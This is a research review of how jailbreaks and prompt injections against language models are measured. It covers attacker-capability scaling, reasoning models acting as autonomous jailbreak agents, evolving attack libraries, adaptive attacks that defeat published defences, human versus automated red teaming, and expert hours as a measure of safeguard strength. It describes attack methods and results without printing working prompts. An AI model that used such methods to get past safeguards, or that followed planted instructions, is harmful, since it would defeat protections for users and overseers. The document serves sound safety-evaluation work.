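To relate success to the difference between the two models, Panfilov and colleagues converted each percentage p into its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For each pair they took the best result among the attack methods. The median line across targets is

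gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Suppose the target scores 80% on MMLU-Pro, so its logit is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39. The best attacker in the experiment scored about 62%, which gives a logit of 0.49 and a gap of −0.90. The logit of the success rate is then 1.73 × (−0.90) − 0.79 = −2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of about 9%. A stronger attacker would have a higher success rate against the same target.

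| Attacker's score | Gap | Predicted success against a target scoring 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | +0.81 | 65% |

An attacker as capable as its target succeeds on less than a third of requests. To succeed on half, an attacker would have to score about 86% on the exam. Doubling the attacker's ratio of right to wrong answers multiplies its odds of success by about 3.3, so a few points matter a lot near the top of the exam. Going from 90% to 95% widens the gap between attacker and target as much as going from 62% to about 77%.

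The last two rows of the table are extrapolations, because no attacker in the experiment scored that high. The formula also describes only typical targets. Panfilov and colleagues left four early Llama models out of the fit because these models were much more robust than their scores predicted. Meta had apparently trained Llama 2 to refuse so readily that it sometimes rejected harmless requests, and the 8B version of Llama 3 seems to have been trained to resist attacks. Later Llama models followed the general trend. Safety training can therefore make a model hard to attack even when the attacker is far more capable.

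Special training can also strengthen an attacker without raising its exam score. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) describes reinforcement-trained attacker models with only a billion parameters that jailbreak much larger models. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their formula may miss such cases, but point out that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones.

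With those exceptions, the results suggest that a stronger attacker model makes an unchanged target easier to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues also use them to predict that human attackers, whose abilities stay roughly constant, will become less effective as targets improve.

### Reasoning models as attackers

PAIR and TAP use a fair amount of scaffolding around the attacker model. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before they answer, could jailbreak other models without it. They gave four reasoning models written instructions and a harmful goal, then let each hold a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further human intervention. Unlike PAIR's targets, these targets saw the whole conversation, so the attacker could begin with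 small talk and escalate gradually.

The headline success rate is 97.14% on 70 requests, meaning that for 68 of them, at least one attacker got the worst possible answer from at least one target. With four attackers, nine targets and ten turns, each request had 360 chances to succeed. The rates for individual targets are more informative, though they still combine all four attackers.

| Target | Requests that at least one attacker got through |
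|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

The rate for Claude 4 Sonnet comes from just two requests, but the difference between the lowest and highest rates is too large to be chance. *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025, preprint) gives 95% confidence intervals of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 80.8% to 95.1% for DeepSeek-V3.

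The attackers differed just as much. DeepSeek-R1 jailbroke at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 tended to reveal its tactics to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues had trained such reluctance out of their attackers, while Hagendorff and colleagues used the models as released, which may explain some of the failures.

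Reasoning probably helps a model jailbreak others, but it clearly isn't enough. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that it is essential, because DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason in this way, produced only four top-scoring answers out of 900 as the attacker. But its average harm score, 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 5, was higher than the 0.55 of Qwen3 235B, which does reason. The comparison is rough, since DeepSeek-V3 attempted only ten of the requests.

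The human contribution was small but necessary. Hagendorff and colleagues refined the instructions through extensive pretesting. A brief order to jailbreak the target did not work, and the instructions also suggested persuasive strategies, explained how to handle refusals, and told the attacker that it had several turns. The attackers mostly used the suggested strategies, such as flattery and educational pretexts, and added few of their own. Hagendorff and colleagues did not publish the instructions, so a layman who wants to repeat the experiment has to write and test new ones, though anyone who obtains the finished text only has to paste it in.

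### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

By 2026, developers had trained their models against many of these methods. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested how much still worked against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Franco posted the study in June and later added Fable 5.1. The attacker models were open Qwen models whose refusals had already been removed, so this time they needed no retraining. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, all from different companies, rated the answer harmful.

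| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| PAIR (incomplete runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not run |
| PAP, one persuasive message | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.2% | 0.04% | not run |

Fixed ways of disguising a harmful request, which once took some ingenuity to invent, now almost never work against these models. The attacks that still work usually succeed early. With TAP, about half of the successes against Fable 5 came at the first step, so further steps added less than one might expect.

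A large capability gap between modest open attackers and frontier targets would help explain these low rates. But capability alone doesn't explain why Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, was jailbroken most often. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two and did not rerun Fable 5 with it, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the target and how much from the attacker.

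Some of Fable 5's apparent robustness comes from not answering. It returned an empty response to 44% of the TAP and PAP attempts, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among TAP attempts that did get an answer, the success rates were close, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. An attacker who gets an empty response has still failed, so the difficulty of an attack should be judged by its success rate over all attempts, which is lower. But the higher rate among answered attempts suggests that an update that makes Fable 5 return fewer empty responses could also make it easier to jailbreak.

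Average success rates also hide how much a model's resistance varies by type of request. TAP and PAP together succeeded on 22% of requests to Opus 4.8 for help developing software exploits, but on none of the same requests to either Fable model. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation, where the two attacks succeeded on 46% of requests. A single rating for "jailbreaking Fable 5.1" would hide that it is harder for someone who wants an exploit than for someone who wants to manipulate a partner.

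### Libraries of reusable attacks

PAIR starts every request with the same instructions and keeps nothing from earlier requests. Newer programs keep a library of attack methods and add to it. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, August 2026) starts with 16 methods from papers, code collections and websites. It first tries the methods that have worked best on similar requests. It then looks for patterns among the failures and revises old methods, combines them or creates new ones. Wen and colleagues published the code.

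The table compares their results on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, with TAP's results for the same number of queries.

| Target | Starting library, 10 queries | Expanded library, 30 queries | TAP, 30 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| GLM 5.2 | 66% | 81% | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42% | 51% | 78% |

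The library made the biggest difference on GPT-5.4. Extra queries can't account for most of that gain, because TAP's success rate rose only from 20% to 29% with 30 queries instead of 10. However, the program developed its new methods on the same requests it had failed on, which inflates the result. When Wen and colleagues tried seven of the new methods on other requests, with one attempt each, the methods succeeded 36% of the time on average against the models they were developed against. TAP, then almost three years old, still did better on three of the five targets, though the expanded library did better on all five with HarmBench.

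In October, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) presented a larger library in *RedDarwin*. They turned 47 published jailbreak methods into programs with a common interface. A coding agent then revised and recombined these, producing 65 new versions good enough to keep. Revision improved 44 of the 47 originals and raised their average success rate during development from 19% to 47%. ENISA would count much of what the agent did as expert work.

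Ma and colleagues then let a coding agent choose methods from the library and adapt them, with up to ten queries for each of 50 requests. The agent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol on all 50 requests, Claude Sonnet 5 on 92% and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 80%. The Sol result may be inflated because the agent had developed the methods partly on a related model, GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates can't be compared with Franco's because the targets, requests and judges all differed.

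A smaller test shows how much the library itself contributes. Two coding agents attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 requests, with and without it.

| Agent | No library | 47 original methods | Full library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Code, running Kimi K3 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Grok-Build, running Grok 4.6 | 30% | not tested | 50% |

The agents performed about equally well without the library, but Kimi-Code gained more than twice as much from it. The test used 20 requests, so each one counts for 5 percentage points and the sizes of the gains are uncertain. Still, how much the library helps seems to depend on the agent, which has to pick a suitable method and adapt it, much as a proficient person works from someone else's instructions.

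### What counts as a success

A program that stops at the first answer its judge accepts is also, in effect, searching for the judge's mistakes. In Franco's data on PAIR attacks against Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the answers that the program's judge had accepted. Without the panel, the measured success rate would have been about 49% instead of 7.7%.

The panel members' verdicts also differed. GPT-6 Astra Pro classified 66.5% of the flagged answers as harmful, and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. If one vote had been enough to count an answer as harmful, Opus 4.8 would have been the easiest of the three targets to break. Under any rule requiring at least three votes, the easiest was Fable 5.1. Fable 5 was the hardest under every rule.

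Judges can also miss real jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority verdict of three human experts on 100 answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts most often, at 88%, but wrongly accepted 16% of the failures. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard because it wrongly accepted only 7%. It also missed almost half of the real jailbreaks, so PAIR's published rates may be too low. Judges matter less when researchers regrade everything at the end. When Panfilov and colleagues swapped the judge inside PAIR, the success rate over 25 attempts hardly changed, and a better judge helped only to pick the best prompt.

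Many answers counted as successful jailbreaks are harmful in tone but useless in practice. *JADES* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as instructions to mix "appropriate" materials in an "appropriate" ratio, or a recipe for explosives made of flour and sugar. Its grading method splits a request into up to five smaller questions and scores the answer to each. The method agreed with human graders on 98.5% of 400 answers when each was marked only as a success or a failure. Regrading five well-known attacks this way lowered the success rate of one of them on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 93% to 69%. Complete answers made up at most a quarter of the successes for any attack, and only 5% for PAIR on Vicuna.

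Even a complete answer may be wrong, and a person who can't tell whether it is gains little from the jailbreak. Hagendorff and colleagues found close agreement between their judges and human scores for 100 answers, but they could not confirm that the harmful instructions would work.

The requests used in these tests also cause problems. Hagendorff and colleagues rejected AdvBench because it contained many repetitive or nonsensical items, including requests for videos from models that produce only text. When asked their own requests directly, DeepSeek-V3, the most compliant target, gave a top-scoring answer to only 4% of them. But a model may refuse to explain something that is available in any library. For one of their tests, Chu and colleagues wrote 50 harmful questions and took the correct answers from Wikipedia. Jailbreaking a model to get those answers gives an attacker no uplift, meaning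 no help beyond what other available tools already provide.

Success rates are a better measure of how easy a target is to jailbreak than of how much harm an attacker could do. They are still useful for comparing attacker models on the same target, as long as the requests and the judge stay the same.

### Naming the attacker model and the date

The expertise row in ENISA's method describes a person. When a program writes the jailbreaks, the person running it may be a layman or a proficient user, regardless of whether the attack succeeds on 9% of requests or 65%. The attacker model fits better under equipment, but ENISA grades equipment by purchase price, and many of these models are free to download. If a much stronger free model replaces a weaker one, the expertise and equipment ratings stay the same even though the target has become easier to break.

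The rating should therefore name the attacker model, the target's version and the date. It should also include the attack program, the number of attempts and the judging rule, each of which changed the results above. Another laboratory could then check the rating. For Fable 5, it might read that in mid-2026 someone who could install a published tool, and who ran TAP with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model stripped of its refusals, got harmful answers to 5% of requests, according to four out of five judges.

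Evaluators would also need to renew the rating whenever a better attacker becomes available, even if the target stays the same. Panfilov and colleagues recommend retesting deployed systems whenever a substantially stronger open model is released. The retest should include both the old attacker and the new one. Otherwise, as with Fable 5.1, nobody can tell whether the attacker or the target changed the result.

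## Automated search and human attackers on the same defences

A low attack success rate can mean that a defence is strong or that the attacker was weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but stronger attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team, which included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also had people attack some of the same defences, so the results provide evidence on whether automated search can replace a skilled human attacker.

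The stronger attacks were adaptive, meaning the attacker designs them against the particular defence and revises them after each failure. Many developers had instead tested their defences with a fixed set of old attacks or an unmodified general-purpose program such as GCG.

### The twelve defences

Seven of the twelve defences are additions to an existing AI agent. Spotlighting marks the text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are classifiers that look for injections. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and raises an alarm if the agent still takes the same actions.

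Nasr and colleagues tested these seven on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent with access to email, files and other tools comes across planted instructions. They compared the benchmark's fixed attack with an adaptive search.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
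| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the model in 75% of cases. Anyone who ran only the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. The choice of model also mattered more than most of the defences, since GPT-5 Mini with no defence held up better than Gemini with any defence except PIGuard. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

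Automated attacks also beat the other five defences. MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained to ignore injected instructions, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, but the search reached 96%. A model trained to attack succeeded in every test against StruQ, which uses similar training, and against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks. It reached 98% against RPO, a protective prompt. Data Sentinel has a second model repeat a secret key while reading the suspicious text, and treats a failure as a sign of injection. Its reported miss rate was near zero, but the trained attacker got past it every time.

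### What adapting an attack takes

All the attacks followed the same loop: propose some candidates, score them, keep the best, and use those to propose more. Nasr and colleagues ran it in four ways:

- Gradient search, in the form of GCG, served only against RPO, where it reached 96%. The team considers gradient methods unreliable on language models.
- Reinforcement learning updated the attacker model's own parameters according to how well its attempts scored.
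- Evolutionary search kept a pool of promising attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them eight at a time, another model scored the results, and the program stopped after 800 queries.
- People did the same by hand.

Setting this up took expertise. The team chose scoring rules to suit the defences and checked the successes by hand, because a program can raise its score without achieving anything. In the StruQ experiment, for example, the attacker model scored well just by repeating a phrase many times.

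One part of the adaptation was easy, though, because the team only had to give the trained attacker the method section of the paper describing each defence. Working from such a paper counts as expert work on ENISA's scale, and here a language model did some of it. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about the defence. With a full description, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it started writing injections that applied only in the first of MELON's two runs.

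The success rates don't measure how hard the attacks were. Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether the defences could fail, not how much effort that would take. The number of queries is a rough measure of difficulty. On Gemini, successful searches needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, they needed 58 without a defence and 110 with MELON. These medians exclude failed searches, but a program can easily make a few dozen extra queries.

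### The human competition

More than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text that an agent would read while working, watched the agent reason and act, and tried again. Shorter successful texts earned more points. The search program saw the classifiers' confidence scores, whereas participants beat every challenge without knowing which model they faced or whether a defence was running.

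Success per submission was much lower and is harder to interpret. MELON cut it from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, which suggests that the defence made attacks considerably harder even though somebody eventually got through. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, success per submission rose from 9% to 24% with PromptGuard running. A filter can't make an attack easier, so these rates must also depend on who took part and, probably, on how often they resubmitted shorter versions of a text that already worked.

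Twenty-nine scenarios, each a combination of task, model and defence, appeared in both the competition and the search experiment. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares the combined results of up to several hundred people with a single run of a program whose results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

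The crowd clearly beat the program, but the best individual was only slightly ahead of it. A company that releases a product to the public has to worry about the crowd, but an attacker-skill rating describes one person, and the program was already about as good as a strong competitor.

### Success per attempt, per dollar and per hour

Nasr and colleagues give two reasons why people and programs are hard to compare. Participants in an open competition range from experts to beginners who submit many attempts with little thought, so the average result understates what a skilled attacker can do. The time and money needed per attempt also differ widely, so a program may make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person and still be quicker or cheaper.

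The invented figures below show how the ranking can change with the unit.

| | Human expert | Search program |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 10,000 |
| Time | 10 hours | 40 hours |
| Cost | $1,500 | $1,000 |
| Successes | 10 | 20 |
| Success per attempt | 10% | 0.2% |
| Successes per $1,000 | 6.7 | 20 |
| Successes per hour | 1 | 0.5 |

The expert is 50 times better per attempt and twice as good per hour, but the program is three times better per dollar. If the program's work is split between ten machines, it finishes in four hours for the same money and succeeds five times per hour, which is faster than the expert. Experts could also work in parallel, but someone would first have to recruit ten of them.

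The table leaves out the cost of building the program. If building it costs $30,000, the program becomes cheaper overall only after 300 successes, because each success saves $100 compared with the expert.

Which unit matters depends on what the attacker is short of. A service that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests limits attempts, which favours the expert. If attempts are unlimited, cost or time matters more.

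*AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated prompt-injection attacker, distinguishes success rate from coverage, the number of distinct techniques an attacker can make work. The two measures can rank attackers differently. Twenty successes with one technique may be less useful to a defender than ten successes with ten techniques, since a single fix could stop all twenty.

### Scale AI's study of 2024

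People had a much larger lead a year earlier. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced red teamers working for the data company Scale AI with six automated attacks, including GCG and PAIR. The test used 240 harmful requests from HarmBench against four defences built on Llama 3 8B. Up to three people tried each request, each for at most 30 minutes.

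| Defence | People | Best single program | Any of the programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |
| CYGNET | 70.4% | 0% | 0% |

The study's headline contrast, over 70% for people and single digits for programs, holds for LAT and CYGNET but not for the other two defences. The automated results for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different set-up.

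CYGNET looked more robust than RR in automated tests, but people broke it more often. A developer who relied on the automated results would have chosen the defence that was easier for people to break.

Part of the human advantage came from the rules. Each program had to succeed with a single message, while people could hold a conversation, and 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. The study therefore shows that single-message programs missed multi-turn attacks, but it doesn't show that automation can't find them. Hagendorff and colleagues have since shown that reasoning models can carry out such conversations by themselves. The automated result for RR is also out of date, because the adaptive attacker of 2025 beat Circuit Breakers, which uses RR, on every HarmBench request it tried.

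Li and colleagues warn against concluding that human attackers are better than automated ones. Human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

Jailbreaking skill also didn't make up for missing subject knowledge. In a separate test, the red teamers tried to recover answers to 43 biosecurity questions from a model whose developers had tried to remove that knowledge. The red teamers had no technical training in the field and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so Li and colleagues lifted the time limit. After a total of 240 hours, the red teamers had recovered 51% of the answers, compared with 26% for all six programs combined.

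### Comparisons from 2026

More recent results are mixed. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, tested a defence that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in images. They hired seven expert red teamers for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. The experts submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model, with or without the defence. That comes to about $52 and 22 minutes of work per successful attack.

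Two programs also generated attacks. One learned to write short suffixes, and the other used a language model to search for complete injections. Zhang and colleagues then replayed every attack that the people and programs had found. The table shows the share of tasks on which at least one attack succeeded.

| Target | Text, people only | Text, people and programs | Image, people only | Image, people and programs |
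|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 97.6% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47.6% | 83.3% | 21.4% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 11.9% | 11.9% |

The paper warns against comparing these columns directly, because it counts 42 tasks for people and 45 for the combined test. But the combined percentages for these four models correspond to whole numbers of tasks only if the total is 42, so the columns probably cover the same tasks.

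If so, the programs broke 15 tasks on GPT-5.4 mini that people had missed, but none on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7, the two most robust models. This is weaker evidence for human superiority than it looks, because the experts had worked on both of those models directly, while the programs had developed their attacks only on other models.

The strongest evidence for automation comes from *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an attacker model that OpenAI trained against a group of defender models while they learned to resist it. The training used about as much computing as the later training stages of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI tested the attacker on scenarios from the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported on. The paper reports that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for people. GPT-5.5, used as an attacker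 without this training, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack without testing it on the target, and beat them when it could test.

Wallace and colleagues describe the measure as an average success rate, so the 13% probably doesn't mean that the participants collectively failed on 87% of the scenarios. It can't be compared with the 100% from the 2025 competition, where one success by anyone was enough.

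GPT-Red also discovered a type of attack new to its developers, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning. Another team found it independently at about the same time. The 2025 evolutionary search, by contrast, had produced no strategy that Nasr and colleagues recognized as completely new. People are therefore no longer the only source of new attacks, although Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not.

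OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted all the human attacks in the competition's dataset. Nobody had revised those attacks for the new model, and fixed tests of this kind had misled earlier developers. Developers evidently still see value in new human attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026 and a three-week bug bounty that several AI companies are sponsoring.

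OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so other attackers can't simply run it. Its 84% result shows what a developer can find before release. The GPT-5.5 result is better evidence of what other attackers can do, because it required no special attack training.

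## Red-teaming hours as a measure of safeguard strength

Most of the defences in these comparisons failed against at least one attacker. Commercial products do no better. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If every system eventually breaks, a pass-or-fail result can't separate strong safeguards from weak ones. Developers and evaluators therefore now report how many hours of expert work an attack took, or how many hours a system withstood.

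### Why evaluators count hours

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* calls red teaming by experts and programs "the de facto measure of safeguard efficacy". Anthropic's best-known work on safeguard classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), has "thousands of hours of red teaming" in its subtitle.

Hours are also convenient for estimating risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant gives novices little help in causing large-scale harm. Red teamers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many each person obtains after how much time. The safeguards then enter the calculation as a delay:

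p_after(r/Q + E(r)) = p_before(r/Q)

Here p is the attacker's chance of success after a given time, with or without safeguards. The attacker needs answers to r requests and could get Q of them per day from an unguarded model, and E(r) is the extra time spent evading the safeguards. If someone needs 40 answers at two a day, and evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, their chance of success after 50 days is the same as it would have been after 20 days without safeguards. Many people would give up before day 50, and the developer estimates how many from expert judgements of how long novices persist.

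The developer also converts account bans into hours. When it would have banned a red teamer, it tells them so and adds time to their total, based on how long a separate team needed to get around the identity checks. It doesn't enforce the bans because the red teamers would then spend less time looking for jailbreaks.

Clymer and colleagues require red teamers who are more competent, on average, than the novices they stand in for, so the measured hours are a cautious estimate for novices but not for attackers as skilled as the red team. The delay for attackers can also vanish if somebody shares a universal jailbreak. In a simulation of this with example figures, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, so a developer that could respond within one month had enough time.

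### The tests of Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on examples that a language model writes from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two tests by human attackers. The first was a bug bounty in which 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to jailbreak a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

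Anthropic improved the system and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

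The rules made the public test easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them on a live service.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the bounty's goal was a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. There is a reasonable case for the stricter goal, at least in some fields. In describing its safeguards for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange has to put in far more effort and gets worse results.

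Anthropic's later tests also counted some partial successes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. A universal jailbreak has to do this for all eight. The paper compares four versions of the safeguards.

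| Version | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average (universal) |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours (universal) |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average (high-risk) |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours (high-risk) |

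Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* summarizes the last row as over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence of improvement over the first row, because the final version faced less than a third as many attempts. If it had been exactly as weak as the first version, and each attempt had been equally likely to find a universal jailbreak, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.1 on average and none about 32% of the time. The count of high-risk vulnerabilities is somewhat better evidence, since testers would have found one or none only 12% of the time in a system as weak as the first.

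These numbers may understate the improvement. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and provided practice questions with the marking criteria, which should have made participants more effective.

### What zero successes rule out

Suppose a group of attackers finds universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance that they find none in H hours is e^(−rH). The approximate 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

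e^(−rH) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / H ≈ 3/H

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the total for the final version at 1,736 hours. The upper bound is therefore about 0.0017 universal jailbreaks per hour, or one every 579 hours. The true rate may be far lower, but the test is too short to show that. At the upper bound, ten such attackers working 40 hours a week would find a universal jailbreak about every ten days.

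The public test of 2025 gives a slightly tighter bound, even though one person succeeded. For one success, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and dividing that by 3,700 hours gives a bound of about one universal jailbreak per 780 hours. The two tests used different questions and classifiers, so the tighter bound doesn't mean the older system was stronger. The comparison does show that a result of zero successes means little without the number of hours spent trying.

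All these bounds apply only to attackers like the ones who took part. If 20 of the 1,736 hours came from a specialist who needs 20 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and nobody else could find one, the test would still end with zero successes 37% of the time. Only those 20 hours are evidence about the specialist, so the bound for that person is 3/20 per hour, or about one success every seven hours.

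Something similar happened with the third version in the table. Bounty participants made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this version, using substantial effort and automated tools. Government testers also have such tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes one, built by UK AISI and its American counterpart, that developed a weaker jailbreak into a universal one. An hour of expert time can therefore include a great deal of automated work.

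The formula also treats all hours as interchangeable, but people usually learn about a system as they work on it, so 100 hours from one person are probably worth more than one hour from each of 100 people. The universal jailbreak for the second version took 100 hours to find, while participants in the public test spent 11 hours each on average. An exercise made up of short sessions may miss a jailbreak that takes one person 100 hours, however many people join.

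Time-limited exercises can therefore overestimate security. This matters especially for layered safeguards of this kind because researchers had done little to evaluate or attack them, so their security was unclear (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025).

The hours are approximate. Cunningham and colleagues estimated the total from usage logs, divided into five-minute blocks, but relied on participants' own reports of how long each jailbreak took to develop. Time spent thinking away from the computer would presumably count towards the reported times but not the total.

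### The UK institute's times to a jailbreak

UK AISI reports how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak, rather than how long a crowd goes without finding one. Its best-known comparison tested two models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. The experts needed 10 minutes for the first model and over 7 hours for the second. The UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement".

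The expert broke the first model in 10 minutes by finding and applying a publicly known vulnerability, so that time mostly measures the effort of using an attack. The second model took 7 hours because the expert had to develop a new jailbreak, so its time measures the effort of finding one. The longer time is still good news for the second model's developer, because the public attacks evidently didn't work on that model. But if somebody publishes the new jailbreak and the developer doesn't fix it, the next attacker may need only 10 minutes.

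The 7 hours also don't account for what the experts already knew. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, UK AISI's Xander Davies, whose team had been attacking models for two years, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

Davies also gave times that vary widely with the request and the provider:

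| What the team attacked | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| One model, biological misuse | about 5 hours |
| The same model, other harmful requests | about 10 minutes |
| Recent models from different providers | from about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |

Davies attributes the longer times mainly to investment in safeguards, not to more intelligent models. A company that has worked hard to prevent biological misuse can truthfully report a long time for that category even if the same model remains easy to jailbreak in most other categories.

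The testers improve too. Davies said that whenever defenders had made progress, the team had come up with more sophisticated attacks. Red-teaming time can therefore stay the same from one year to the next even though both sides have improved.

In April 2026, UK AISI tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work, and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but UK AISI couldn't check the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to an earlier configuration, and the test doesn't show how long the released one would have lasted.

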